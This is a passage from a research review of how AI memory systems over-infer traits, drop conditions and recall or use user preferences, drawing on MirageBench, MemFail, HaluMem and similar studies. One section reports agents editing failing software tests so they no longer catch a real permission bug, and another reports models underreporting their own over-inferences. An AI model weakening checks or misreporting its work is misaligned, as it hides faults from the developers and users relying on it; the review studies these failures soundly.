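Having the model check its own claims before they reach memory may not fix this, because models' counts of their own over-inferences can differ widely from the judge's. After each reply, Sun and colleagues asked the model to list the claims it had just made and sort them into the same four classes. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its own claims as over-inferences, the lowest self-reported rate of any model, but the judge's figure for it was 48.7%, the highest the judge gave. Kimi K2.5 had the highest self-reported rate, 58.2%, while the judge's figure for it was 43.1%.

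Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the two rates was −0.60, so models that reported less over-inference tended to do more of it. Sun and colleagues call this the "Self-Monitoring Inversion" and rightly present it as exploratory. The 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, which includes zero. The result also depends heavily on two older or smaller models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Without them, the published rates give a correlation of only about −0.33.

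A simpler explanation is that some models label more strictly than others. The self-audit and the judge also extracted claims separately, and GPT-5.5 listed nearly three times as many claims in its own replies as the judge did. A low number of self-reported over-inferences is therefore a poor reason for a developer to choose a model, whether the true correlation is negative or zero.

Self-checks were more useful for comparing replies from the same model. Sun and colleagues tested whether a model's audit could identify the replies in which the judge found more over-inference than usual for that model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, scores ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-plus, and nine of the 12 models scored about 0.75 or more. A system could use such an audit to decide which of its own claims to check first.

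### How inferred attributes accumulate

The main test has no memory store, so Sun and colleagues added a pilot study with one. The model starts with the three facts about a persona and receives one new message in each of eight rounds. After each message, it updates a profile with fields for observations, preferences, personality traits, demographics and predictions. The old profile stays in the prompt, so the model rereads its earlier guesses each round.

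GPT-5.5 held an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the eighth, more than ten for every fact or message it had received. GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 also passed 100. Growth was close to linear for nine of the 12 models. The five models that added attributes fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% of them per round, while Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4-nano removed 70–82% and mostly replaced one set of guesses with another.

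No model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it, which is more worrying than the growth. In round two, GPT-5.5 recorded that one persona had an "urban professional lifestyle". In round seven, the persona described visiting a big city for fun for the first time, but the entry stayed. A model might likewise keep the entry "avoids social events" for the birthday planner after the user mentioned having just hosted a party for thirty people.

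These numbers are rough, because there were only two personas. The prompt also encourages models to accumulate entries, with the instruction "Do not remove earlier entries unless the new message directly contradicts them" and a field named "predictions" for guesses. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the small number of personas and rely on the contrast between models, which all received the same prompt. The instruction allows removal when a new message contradicts an entry, so it doesn't excuse the failure to correct the "urban" entry. But the pilot counted the attributes without judging them, so many of the 125 could have been reasonable.

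### How far the 41.6% applies to memory

MirageBench is a fair test of what models write when someone asks for a personal text and gives them little information, but a less direct test of what they would store. Asking a chatbot to describe an apartment it has never seen invites it to invent details, and the system prompt adds, "Be specific and personalized in your responses." The judge counts even a hedged statement, such as that the apartment "probably" has a modern design, as a claim about the user. Without the home and letter requests, the rate across the other four falls to about 34%.

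The rules also count as fabricated some claims that the request itself implies. When a user asked for a weekend itinerary, the reply treated them as planning a trip. Both the judge and the human annotator classed "The user is planning a weekend trip" as fabricated because none of the three facts mentions a trip. Sun and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a system has no special access to a user's intentions, but they accept that it makes the rates for such tasks an upper bound.

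In another respect, the test may be too lenient. A single late night was enough for "might be a night owl" to count as reasonable, though the claim turns one event into a possible trait. By the same standard, a judge might well accept "user avoids social events" after three cancellations. MirageBench is good at detecting claims with no basis, but the dinner error starts from real events.

The 41.6% looks hard to square with ChatGPT's stored memories, where Dash and colleagues found weak or no support for 9%. Part of the explanation could be that the two judges drew the line in different places, but this can't account for most of it. If anything short of a restatement counts against the model, the figures become 74% and 23%, and the gap is still threefold. The models in the two studies were doing different jobs:

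| What the judge rated | Evidence available | Share it faulted |
|---|---|---|
| Entries that ChatGPT stored about real users | The user's messages in that conversation and earlier memories | 9% |
| Claims in MirageBench's letters, profiles and other texts | Three facts | 41.6% on average |
| Inferences that the same 12 models listed on request | Three facts | 0.7% to 4.6%, depending on the model |

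The last row comes from another part of MirageBench, in which Sun and colleagues gave each model the three facts and asked it to list what it could reasonably infer and explain each inference. The judge rated very few of those inferences as incorrect. The models, the facts and the judge were the same as in the main test, so the change in the request must account for most of the difference. Storing a memory is closer to listing what is known about someone than to writing them a reference letter. ChatGPT could also choose when to store something, and did so after only about one message in eleven, whereas a model in MirageBench has to write a whole letter from three facts.

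An invented claim damages memory only if the write step later saves it. That could happen in systems that summarise both sides of a conversation, and probably did when ChatGPT saved the creative director's job that it had apparently made up. This risk is one reason Sun and colleagues want systems to label each memory as stated or inferred.

Models can also infer too little. *BayesBench* (2026) described four types of film viewer to a model, gave it up to 50 of one person's ratings, one at a time, and asked how likely each type was. Larger models put more and more probability on the right type, but less than an exact calculation like the one for the dinners would. The films' titles and genres were hidden, so the models had no stereotypes to draw on. Models that infer too little when asked for a probability, yet invent details when asked for a letter, probably don't have a general tendency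 to believe too much about people. It seems more likely that they treat a request for a personal text as permission to make up missing details.

### Tests with similar events and different causes

No published experiment seems to give a model several events that look alike, vary only their causes, and check which traits it stores. Researchers have measured over-generalisation only indirectly, and the closest evidence comes from programming.

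In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repair software tests over ten sessions and keep a note for later. The code was correct and locked, but the test still checked for its old behaviour, so updating the test was the right repair. A typical note read, "solution.py is frozen; when a test disagrees, update the test." The agents then faced 50 cases that looked the same, with locked code and a failing test, but this time the code was broken and the test was right. In one case, a permission check gave administrator rights to anyone with an unknown role.

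In 82.3% of attempts with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault. The rate was 3.2% without memory and 0.8% with the full transcripts of the earlier sessions. The transcripts recorded why each repair had been right, including a deliberate change to the code by its original developers, whereas typical notes kept only the rule. This fits the dinner calculation well, but the loss of the causes may not explain the whole difference, because a short rule also reads more like an instruction than a long record does. Full transcripts don't always protect a model, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the test in this way in 44.7% of attempts with them and 11.0% without memory.

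Liang and colleagues separate these two errors formally. They define sc(H) as the set of situations in which the original events justify acting on a preference, and sc(m) as the set that the stored memory covers. An error occurs at the write step when sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H). An error in use occurs when the agent acts on the preference outside both sets, although the memory recorded the preference's limits. A transcript is the history itself, so any mistake the agent makes with one must be an error in use.

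The other experiments concern what users ask for, which is closer to a trait. During minor coding chores such as deleting an old to-do file, a user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. Five Claude models wrote 599 notes about such sessions, and a model judge rated 93% of them as broader than the instruction. One note read "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". The 93% figure depends on how one interprets the instruction. "You don't need to keep asking me", one of the six phrasings in the experiment, sets no clear limit, and a human assistant might also take it as a general wish. A second version is more convincing because the user said "you should prioritize speed here", and "here" sets a limit. Only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that task.

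In a further experiment, the user described a painful event such as losing a pet or a job, asked for kindness instead of advice, and mentioned a hobby in which criticism hurts. About 48% of the resulting notes contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work. When the user instead described a setback that uncritical feedback had caused, 92% did. Because each session contained only one episode, these results show how a model turns a single event into a standing rule, but not how it combines several events with different causes.

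Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested whether agents apply a preference only in the setting where it belongs. Four simulated users reacted to an assistant over 99 sessions at work and in private life. For 18 pairs of preferences, the user wanted one thing at work and another at home, and an agent scored only if it got both right. Agents with a memory file, which a model had condensed from past sessions, got both right in 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory. This drop is equivalent to only about one pair in 18, so it could be chance. The same file raised accuracy over all preferences from 49.6% to 59.2%.

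Agents with the file applied a user's preference from one setting to the other in 26.9% of cases. Some of this may reflect the agents' habits, since an agent that always behaves the same way will also treat work and home alike. But in at least one case the file caused the error. A user had asked in a private session to handle one task at a time, and the file listed this as a general rule. Most of the agents then followed it at work, where the user wanted related topics organised together.

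Other tests vary the circumstances only after the memory exists. *PairPref* (2026) changes the situation while keeping a user's preference and request the same, to test whether a model can identify when the preference applies. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores two preferences that hold under different conditions and checks whether a system retrieves the right one. In both, the preferences are true by design, so neither can show whether a model would have inferred a false one.

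There is also evidence that models mistake a surface feature for the reason behind it, but it comes from puzzles and simulated tasks. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory paired the word "Tuesday" with doubling a total, and the agent doubled again on a new problem despite an instruction not to. *MemTrapBench* (2026) includes 350 problems in which a strategy that worked before is wrong for the new case. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) has the clearest example of the mistake occurring when a model writes to memory. In a simulated science laboratory, a model repeatedly updated its memory and produced the advice that changing the state of a substance may require a lighter, fire source or oven. This groups freezing with melting and boiling, although freezing requires cooling. Garg and colleagues count a similar loss of detail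 as a summary error when a system stores a liking for "sushi" as "Asian food", though there the category is too broad and no cause is involved.

Researchers could easily test whether a model takes causes into account by writing three versions of the same chat history, each with three cancelled dinners. In the first version, outside events force the cancellations. In the second, the user says each time that they didn't feel like going, and in the third the user gives no reason. A model that takes causes into account should store "avoids social events" rarely in the first version and often in the second, and should mark it as uncertain in the third. A model that stored the trait equally often in all three would be responding only to the cancellations.

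## Experiments on what is lost when a memory is written

In the dinner example, reaching the right conclusion depended on whether the write step had stored the fever, the strike and the deadline. To measure how often such facts go missing, researchers compare what a model kept with the original interviews, short essays or simulated chats. Some check the stored text directly. Others give it to a second model and ask it questions, which also tests whether the missing facts mattered.

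### Concrete details against traits

In *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model write two memories of the same person and compared how well each predicted what that person said next. They used a private collection of English-language user-research interviews conducted by an AI. The main experiments used 1,768 questions put to 188 people.

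The model read what the person had said early in the interview and wrote two descriptions of about 100 words each. The prompt for the concrete memory required "the actual objects, places, events, amounts and people they mentioned". The prompt for the trait memory forbade all of these and allowed "only generalisations about what kind of person they are". In the dinners example, the concrete memory might include the fever and the train strike, but for the trait memory the model would have to write something like "tends to withdraw from social plans".

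A model then received one of the two descriptions, the person's answers to a short screening questionnaire, and a question from later in the interview. It had to write the reply that this person would give. An LLM judge compared the prediction with the real reply and gave a grade:

- 0 if the prediction contradicted the reply on a core point or was off topic
- 1 if it went in the same general direction but had different or missing core content
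- 2 if the core content matched and the details differed
- 3 if the core content matched and the prediction was about as specific as the reply

The content score is the grade divided by 3, averaged over all questions.

Predictions from the concrete memory scored 0.2636 and those from the trait memory scored 0.2477, a difference of 0.0158 (95% interval 0.0044 to 0.0271). When Qin and colleagues regenerated all the answers for a larger experiment, the concrete memory scored 0.0140 higher, so the result does not depend on one set of answers.

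The difference of 0.0158 is small, equivalent to one answer in about 21 being graded one point higher. Both scores are also low, equivalent to an average grade of about 0.8 out of 3. People's replies in interviews are hard to predict, and even a model that read both sides of the conversation up to the question scored 0.324.

Length might explain some or all of the difference, because the concrete memories averaged 112 words and the trait memories 95. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs whose lengths differed by at most 15 words, and the concrete memories still led by 0.0148, with an interval just above zero (0.0006 to 0.0288). With a limit of 10 words, the interval included zero. Fewer pairs meet the stricter limit, so the change in result could reflect the smaller sample or a real effect of length.

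The experiment also had no version without a memory, so it can't show how much the trait descriptions helped. They may have been quite useful, though less so than the facts. Qin and colleagues didn't check whether the traits were true, and even an accurate description of someone's character could be less useful than a list of their purchases if the next question is about a purchase. The result is therefore evidence about storing a conclusion without the facts behind it, and provides little evidence about over-inference.

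### How much more the full record contains

Writing a concrete memory also loses information. In the larger experiment, a model that received everything the person had said early in the interview, up to 12,000 characters, scored 0.2858, compared with 0.2607 for the concrete memory. On the questions graded in both conditions, the full record scored 0.0253 higher, with an interval from 0.0154 to 0.0353. It scored 0.0392 higher than the trait memory. By these figures, about a third of the trait memory's loss came from replacing specifics with generalities, and the concrete memory shared the other two-thirds. Qin and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the interval is well above zero.

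Extra computation did not make up for the missing details. Qin and colleagues had the model write three predictions from the same concrete memory and merge them into one, which lowered the score by 0.0123. They also asked a model to pick the best of the three. Always choosing the best one would have scored 0.317, above the score for the full record, because some guesses happened to be much better than others. But when the three predictions had different grades, the model picked a top one 47.5% of the time, compared with 47.7% for random choice. If the memory omits the fever, a model cannot tell which guess about the cancelled dinner is right. A system can recover that evidence when the question arrives only if it has kept the original text.

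### The person's own sentences at equal length

The full record was about three times as long as the concrete memory, so it could have done better only because it contained more text. To test this, Qin and colleagues designed OwnWords, a method that keeps some of the person's sentences unchanged, up to the length of the written memory. It uses a model only for the final answer. A program splits the record into sentences, scores each against the question with BM25, and adds the highest-scoring sentences until no more fit. It then puts them in their original order.

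For each word that the question shares with a sentence, the program adds

ln(1 + (n − m + 0.5) / (m + 0.5)) × 2.2f / (f + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75L))

Here n is the number of sentences in the record, m is the number that contain the word, f is how often the word occurs in this sentence, and L is the sentence's length divided by the average. The first factor gives rare words more weight. In a record of 40 sentences, a word that appears in only one adds 3.31 to the score of a sentence of average length, while a word that appears in half of them adds 0.69. The second factor limits how much a repeated word can add and lowers the scores of long sentences.

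The main test used 500 people from outside the original group, with five questions each. OwnWords scored 0.2769 and the concrete memory 0.2643, a difference of 0.0127 with an interval from 0.0037 to 0.0217. OwnWords had the better grade on 415 questions and the worse one on 332, and the two tied on the other 1,753. The difference was larger, 0.0188, with a second judge from another company.

There are two reasons for caution about this result. Qin and colleagues decided to run the larger test after seeing an earlier one on 84 people, which gave a similar difference (0.0117) but an interval that included zero. They also discovered later that 156 of the 500 people appeared in files from their earlier exploratory work. Without those people, the difference is 0.0099 and the interval barely includes zero.

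In a comparison on another 300 people, Mem0, an existing memory system, scored 0.2551, about the same as the concrete memory (0.2542) and below OwnWords (0.2729). Mem0 used an average of 569 of the 717 characters it was allowed and retrieved nothing for 38 of the 1,500 questions, so retrieval may explain part of its disadvantage.

Qin and colleagues also varied the length of the memory for the same 300 people:

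| Length requested | Typical length written | Lead of OwnWords over a memory of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 54 words | 0.0200 |
| 100 words | 103 words | 0.0169 |
| 200 words | 187 words | 0.0231 |
| 400 words | 318 words | 0.0269 |

At the length in the bottom row, the entire record fitted into the same space as the memory for 53% of the questions, so the model writing the memory didn't need to leave anything out. Yet across all lengths, where the record fitted in full, the original text still scored higher than the memory, so a shortage of space can't explain the difference. The same happened in a further group of 114 people.

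The cause remains unclear. Rewriting may blur details even when there is room for them. But predictions based on people's own sentences were also shorter, which left fewer chances to contradict the real reply. The judge may also have favoured wording that resembled the person's own, even though it was told to ignore style. No human rated any of the predictions.

Choosing sentences to suit the question seems to have mattered very little. A simpler method, which ignored the question and kept only the latest sentences that fitted, also beat the written memory at every length. OwnWords led this method by only 0.0008, with an interval from −0.0054 to 0.0068. This may be because the latest remarks in an interview are often close in subject to the next question, whereas a chatbot that kept only the latest messages would have lost the March dinner by June.

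Results from surveys were mixed. Qin and colleagues used Twin-2K-500, a public set of survey answers, to predict people's answers in a later round, and scored the predictions against the recorded answers without a judge. In two samples of 400 people, OwnWords came closer than the written memory on questions with ordered answers, such as a scale of agreement, but by less than 1% of the scale. It was no better at predicting the exact option, and in the second sample it was slightly worse. The advantage may be so much weaker than in interviews because part of the gain there came from the judge's preference for certain wording, which could not affect the survey scores. Survey answers are also already short and specific, so less is lost when a model rewrites them.

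### Locating a loss with MemFail

Predicting someone's next remark is an indirect way to detect a missing fact, since most facts in an interview have no bearing on any one question. Garg and colleagues tested for missing facts more directly in MemFail by planting facts in short texts and asking questions that depend on them.

They describe a memory system as three operations. H is the conversation, M is the memory store, Q is a later question, and R is the set of memories retrieved for it:

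H′ = summarise(H)

M′ = store(H′, M)

R = retrieve(Q, H, M′)

In a summary failure, the summary omits or distorts something important in H, as when "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" becomes "allergic to peanuts". In a storage failure, the system doesn't store new information properly. For example, it might reject "Dan likes burgers" because it wrongly treats this as contradicting "Dan likes pizza". In a retrieval failure, the search misses a memory needed to answer the question. If the model receives the right memories and still answers wrongly, Garg and colleagues call it a reasoning failure and don't attribute it to the memory system.

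Most open-source systems summarise and store in a single operation, so an outside observer sees only the final contents of the store. An LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, therefore checks each fact that a question needs in this order:

1. If the store contains no trace of the fact, the judge records a storage error. Even a heavily compressed version or one attached to the wrong person counts as a trace.
2. If a trace exists but critical details are missing, it records a summary error.
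3. If the stored version is sound but the search did not return it, it records a retrieval error.
4. If the search returned it but the answer is still wrong, it records a reasoning error.

The judge stops at the first check that fails. A fact that lost its condition in the write step might also have been impossible to find later, but it counts only as a summary error. The count for each step therefore includes only the facts that failed there first, and fixing that step would not recover all of them.

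The judge and human graders agreed on 98.4% of 364 classifications. The sample contained no reasoning errors, so it doesn't show whether the judge can recognise them. All six disagreements involved summary errors, which suggests that this category has the least certain boundaries. The published examples are not entirely consistent with the paper's own rules either. In one, a cat called Pixel watches birds only from the kitchen windowsill, and the system stored that Pixel is "often drawn" to that window. Garg and colleagues list this as a storage failure, but under their rules it is a summary error, because a trace of the fact survives without its condition.

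### Conditions that disappear

Conditional-Facts is the MemFail test closest to the dinner example. Each item includes a short essay about an invented person, pet or character who does something only under a certain condition, along with unrelated facts. The system stores the essay, and a model must later say whether the behaviour would occur in a particular situation. Storing the behaviour without its condition is much like storing "cancels dinners" without "when a child is sick".

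One character, Thorne, builds miniature clockwork automatons "only when his motivation is 8 out of 10 or higher". The retrieved memories included the automatons and a motivation chart on the workshop wall, with stickers for weeks when his focus spikes, but not the threshold of 8. The model should have answered no when asked whether Thorne would start building at a motivation of about 5 out of 10. It replied that he probably would not begin a full build but might tinker.

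Other items lost their conditions similarly. Captain Aurelio recites a naval proverb only when someone offers him black tea. The memories preserved three candidate versions of the proverb's text, but not the rule about the tea. A cat called Mochi naps on a toy mouse after five uninterrupted minutes of chasing a laser pointer. The system kept the nap and a general fondness for chasing, but not the five-minute condition. A model asked to summarise a character would naturally keep the behaviour as a fact about the character and drop the condition as a detail.

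The test has an easy and a hard version, which use the same characters and rules and have 100 questions each. In the easy version, one sentence states the whole rule, so a system that copies the sentence can succeed. In the hard version, the behaviour, the condition and a hint that links them are in separate sentences, with other material in between. All four systems that Garg and colleagues tested made summary errors on the hard version.

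Some of those errors may come from the test. The prompt for writing hard essays prohibits phrases such as "only when" and "only if", and calls for softer ones such as "most of the time it happens". The system may therefore read that something usually happens, while the answer key requires a strict rule. Thorne's memories seem to come from a hard essay, because the behaviour and the motivation chart appear separately. If so, the system never read the sentence with "only when", and the essay may not have stated the threshold clearly.

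The answer key also contains a logical error in at least one question. Marek gives a carved wooden coin only to people he has been friends with for at least seven years. A friend of eight years asks whether he will give her one, and the key's answer is yes. But the rule doesn't require Marek to give a coin to every friend who qualifies. The model answered "Probably — but not guaranteed", which is arguably right, but Garg and colleagues count it as a reasoning failure. Questions where the condition is not met, such as Thorne's, don't have this problem. The easy version has 68 such questions, so a model that always answered no would score 68% without any memory.

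### Four systems with different losses

Garg and colleagues tested four open-source systems, Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem. A-MEM writes descriptive notes and links them. SimpleMem filters and compresses the conversation. StructMem turns the conversation into a graph of linked people, things and events.

StructMem did well on Conditional-Facts, probably because a graph can directly represent the link between a behaviour and its condition. It did very badly on Coexisting-Facts, where a user mentions several preferences in separate conversations and then asks a question that needs all of them, such as which hats to pack for a week of mixed weather. Mem0 showed the opposite pattern.

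Mem0 was also the only system with many storage errors. These were most frequent on Persona-Retrieval, which has the longest essays. Mem0's model saves each fact with a separate command, and it issued too few commands to cover a long text. If a user explained all three cancellations in one long message, Mem0 might store only the first. A-MEM made fewer summary errors because its notes are long, but it used far more text than the other systems and did no better on tests that depend on search.

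Retrieving more memories per question helped on tests where search was the main problem, but made little difference where summary errors dominated. This is to be expected, since no search can find a threshold that the write step has deleted.

### Why a stronger model did not help

Garg and colleagues varied the model that wrote the memories in each system, using GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 among others, and kept GPT-5-mini as the model that answered the questions. Stronger models did not improve results on most tests and sometimes made them worse. They tended to write longer memories, which crowded the answering model's context window.

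A more basic difficulty is that Claude has to "decide what's worth remembering before it knows what's next", as Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) puts it. A stronger model can understand that Thorne needs a motivation of 8 and still drop the number, because nothing in the essay marks it as more important than the ticking of the automatons. Greater intelligence helps only if the model can guess what will matter later or is told to keep every condition.

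Garg and colleagues conclude that the design of current systems limits them more than the intelligence of the models does. That is plausible, but their evidence doesn't fully support it. Most of the models they tested were small. With 100 questions per test, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement. They also didn't change the systems' prompts. A strong model told to write short notes and never to omit a condition might do better than any they tested.

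### Where verbatim storage helps

Storing text verbatim prevents summary errors because no model rewrites it. Garg and colleagues include such a system, Verbatim-RAG, as a baseline. On the easy version of Conditional-Facts, its store would still contain the sentence that states the whole rule.

A search may miss a detail stored in a long memory. If a passage covers a job, a holiday and a hat, its embedding blends all three, and a question about hats may be closer to a shorter text on clothing. Garg and colleagues saw this on Coexisting-Facts, where accuracy was lower with longer memories. On the hard version of Conditional-Facts and on Persona-Retrieval, accuracy was generally higher with longer memories, because they were more likely to include the detail needed to answer the question.

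Keeping the exact words also doesn't connect facts from different conversations. In the Long-Hop test, one text says that Carlos adores rainy afternoons, another that rainy afternoons prompt him to bake banana bread, and a third that banana bread makes him post cheerful photos. The question is what he ends up doing on the afternoons he adores. One search returned the first fact and an unrelated note about someone who wears bright scarves on foggy mornings. The sentence about photos mentions neither rain nor afternoons, so it has little in common with the question even if the system stored it word for word.

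Qin and colleagues could get such good results from original sentences because their records were short, typically about 2,000 characters from a single interview, and a large part of each fitted into the prompt. When less than a quarter of the record fitted, the original sentences had only a small and uncertain advantage over the written memory. With months of chats, a far smaller share would fit. Yuan and colleagues' comparison of write strategies on LoCoMo, which has long conversations, is closer to this situation.

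### Facts missed and invented at extraction

MemFail's texts are short, at most about 300 tokens on average. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tests memory systems on conversations of a more realistic length, with sessions that average 8,300 tokens. It simulates 20 users who talk to an assistant over many years as their jobs, health, friendships and tastes change. For each session, it lists the facts a system should store, 14,948 in all. Human annotators checked more than half of the sessions and judged 95.7% of the material correct.

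After each session, GPT-4o compared the system's new entries with this list. Three of the measures bear directly on what is lost or added:

recall = facts stored correctly / facts that should have been stored

accuracy = total score of the stored entries / number of stored entries

false-memory resistance = planted falsehoods ignored / all planted falsehoods

The planted falsehoods are details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. In one example, the user's friends are Linda and Joseph, but the assistant refers to Linda and Mark, and the system stores Mark.

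| System | Recall | Accuracy | False-memory resistance | Entries stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 16,291 |
| Mem0 with a graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 16,230 |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 17,081 |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 71,793 |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 22,551 |

Four of the five systems missed more than half of the facts. MemOS found far more, but it stored nearly five entries for every fact on the list and accepted more than half of the planted falsehoods. Memobase accepted the fewest falsehoods, probably because it captured so little. High resistance to falsehoods is therefore a sign of good filtering only if recall is also high. Six of the nine authors work at MemTensor, the company that develops MemOS, so its lead in recall needs an independent test.

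Chen and colleagues also report a recall figure that gives important facts more weight. For Mem0 it is 65.0%, and they take the increase over plain recall as a sign that the systems prioritise important facts. This is only partly justified, because the weighted figure also gives half credit for partly captured facts, while the plain figure gives none.

They interpret accuracy below 62% as a high rate of invented or mistaken memories, but the errors are very unevenly distributed. Mem0's entries that matched a fact on the list scored 86%, so its other 5,700 or so entries must have averaged about 14% to bring the overall figure down to 61%. The same calculation gives between 4% and 15% for the other systems. When these systems recorded a fact they were supposed to record, they mostly got it right, and the errors were mainly in the other entries they stored.

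Some of that other material may be harmless. In a longer version of the test, Chen and colleagues added general-knowledge questions, mathematics problems and other irrelevant exchanges to the same conversations. Supermemory then stored more than three times as many entries, and its accuracy fell to 29.7%. A system that records a true fact from one of those exchanges clutters its memory but invents nothing, and GPT-4o may have marked such entries as inaccurate because they had nothing to do with the user.

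The systems' results also differed more on the longer version. MemOS raised its recall to 81.9% but ignored only 28.9% of the planted falsehoods. Mem0 captured 3.2% of the facts, after storing 2,433 entries instead of 16,291. The personal facts were the same in both versions, so unrelated questions about physics or history could be enough to make a system lose what a user said about themselves.

If a system fails to store a fact, it also can't update that fact later. When a user's circumstances changed, Mem0 failed to make 74% of the required updates and MemOS 37%. Chen and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the earlier omissions.

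HaluMem's results appear to contradict those of MemFail, in which storage failures were rare outside Mem0, but they can both be true of the same system. MemFail counts a fact as stored if any trace of it survives, while HaluMem's recall requires the fact to be correct. MemFail also gave systems only a paragraph to remember, while HaluMem gave them sessions that would fill a dozen pages or more. A system may keep a trace of nearly everything in a short text and lose half the facts in a long one.

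The accuracy figures also look much worse than the 9% of poorly supported entries that Dash and colleagues found for ChatGPT, but ChatGPT saved entries far less often than Mem0 or MemOS did in HaluMem. Mem0 stored roughly one entry for every two exchanges, and MemOS stored more than two per exchange. HaluMem's conversations also contained deliberately planted falsehoods, unlike the donated chats.

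Chen and colleagues divided the facts into events, relationships and persona memories, which cover a user's background, circumstances and preferences. Five of the six systems they tested captured persona memories more often than events. Mem0 captured 33.7% of persona memories and 29.7% of events, and Memobase captured 13.4% and 5.1%. The sixth system, MemOS, did slightly better on events. The persona memories in HaluMem are things the user stated, so they are not over-inferences. But the grounding facts for a trait are mostly events, like a fever in March or a strike in April, and most of these systems missed events more often than persona memories.

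## Tests of whether remembered facts change what a model does

A request for a party menu doesn't indicate that Ines's allergy matters, unlike a direct question about the allergy. Several research groups have therefore built tests in which the model receives an ordinary message and has to work out that something from the past is relevant.

### Testing recall and use on the same preference

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tests whether a system can recall facts about a user and whether it uses those same facts. The researchers chose 50 invented personas and 20 "preferences" for each, including medical conditions and emotional difficulties as well as hobbies and tastes. For each of the 1,000 preferences, GPT-5 wrote a recall question and a scenario. For a pollen allergy, the question might be "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", while the scenario asks for a location and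 packing list for a spring picnic without mentioning allergies. The system answered the two in separate sessions, so the question could not serve as a reminder.

Each persona's history has about 80 short conversations, or roughly 30,000 tokens. It comes in three versions, which differ only in how directly the user reveals the 20 preferences:

- In the explicit version, the preference is the main point. The user says that pollen gives them hay fever every spring.
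- In the incidental version, it is a side detail. The user wants help with an email, which mentions frequent sneezing and a meeting at a tea house instead of the park.
- In the inferential version, it follows from what the user does. They describe sneezing on windy days among the blossoms and ask for tablets that won't make them sleepy.

GPT-5 also served as the LLM judge. It compared each reply to a scenario with one that the same model had written without any memory. The reply passed if it seemed to take the preference into account in a way that the other did not. The main result is the utilisation rate:

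utilisation rate = preferences recalled and acted on / preferences recalled

Suppose a system recalls 600 of the 1,000 preferences and acts on 240 of those. Its utilisation rate is 240/600, or 40%. If it also happens to act on 30 of the 400 it could not recall, it passes 27% of all scenarios, but its utilisation rate is still 40%.

### How often systems acted on what they recalled

Feng and colleagues tested 16 systems. Four were models that read the entire history, and the other 12 were retrieval or memory systems that all used GPT-4o-mini to write the answers. Six of them show the range:

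| System | Recalled (average) | Used, explicit | Used, incidental | Used, inferential | Utilisation rate (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet, full history | 76% | 82% | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, full history | 79% | 72% | 47% | 52% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 60% | 72% | 46% | 46% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o, full history | 66% | 38% | 29% | 30% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini with embedding retrieval | 52% | 45% | 19% | 32% | 32% |
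| GPT-4o-mini, full history | 35% | 20% | 12% | 17% | 16.3% |

The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on about two-thirds of what it could recall. It did better on preferences that the user had stated outright, where it acted on 82%. The remaining 18% are still striking because the whole history was in the context window, so a failed search can't explain them.

The averages also give equal weight to groups of very different sizes. GPT-4o-mini recalled 837 of the 1,000 explicit preferences but only 91 of the incidental ones, and acted on about 11 of those. The explicit column is therefore the safest basis for comparing systems.

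Even there, Mem0 raised the share of recalled explicit preferences that GPT-4o-mini acted on from 20% with the full history to 72%. Feng and colleagues suggest that Mem0 presents information in a form the model can act on more easily. This is plausible, since a short list of facts contains much less to distract the model than 80 conversations do. Qin and colleagues found that people's own sentences predicted their replies better than Mem0's facts. That need not conflict with this result, because they compared texts of similar length, while Feng and colleagues compared Mem0's short facts with whole conversations.

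The benefit may also be specific to weak models. *MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026) tested three models on 152 factual questions about one LoCoMo conversation, both with Mem0 and with the full text. GPT-4o-mini scored 78% with Mem0 and 74% with the full text, a difference of about six questions. GPT-6 Luna scored 80% and 92%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95% both ways. These were recall questions, so a strong model might still act on more preferences with Mem0, but it may not gain 38 points as GPT-4o-mini did.

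### Preferences that the text barely supports

All the systems except BM25 recalled fewer incidental preferences than inferential ones. Claude recalled 49% of the incidental preferences and 80% of the inferential ones. Feng and colleagues explain that an incidental preference is never the focus of the conversation, while an inferential one comes with a whole conversation on a related subject.

Some of the incidental conversations may also contain too little evidence. In one published excerpt, a user with a pollen allergy lingers in the house and takes out a pipe only in the cooler evening hours. The excerpt is shortened, but those words alone don't justify concluding that the user has a pollen allergy. The test would still count that conclusion as correct recall. A cautious system that declined to draw such conclusions would score lower on recall here but do better on a test like MirageBench.

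### Health and therapy preferences

Feng and colleagues report that systems made least use of health preferences, followed by those about therapy and emotions. These are the cases where a failure could do the most harm. Averaged over all 16 systems, the utilisation rates were about 23% for health and 29% for therapy, against 35% or 36% for the other three types. Individual systems differed a good deal:

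| Type of preference | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | Gemini 3.1 Flash | Claude 4.6 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and medical | 5% | 16% | 45% | 62% | 71% |
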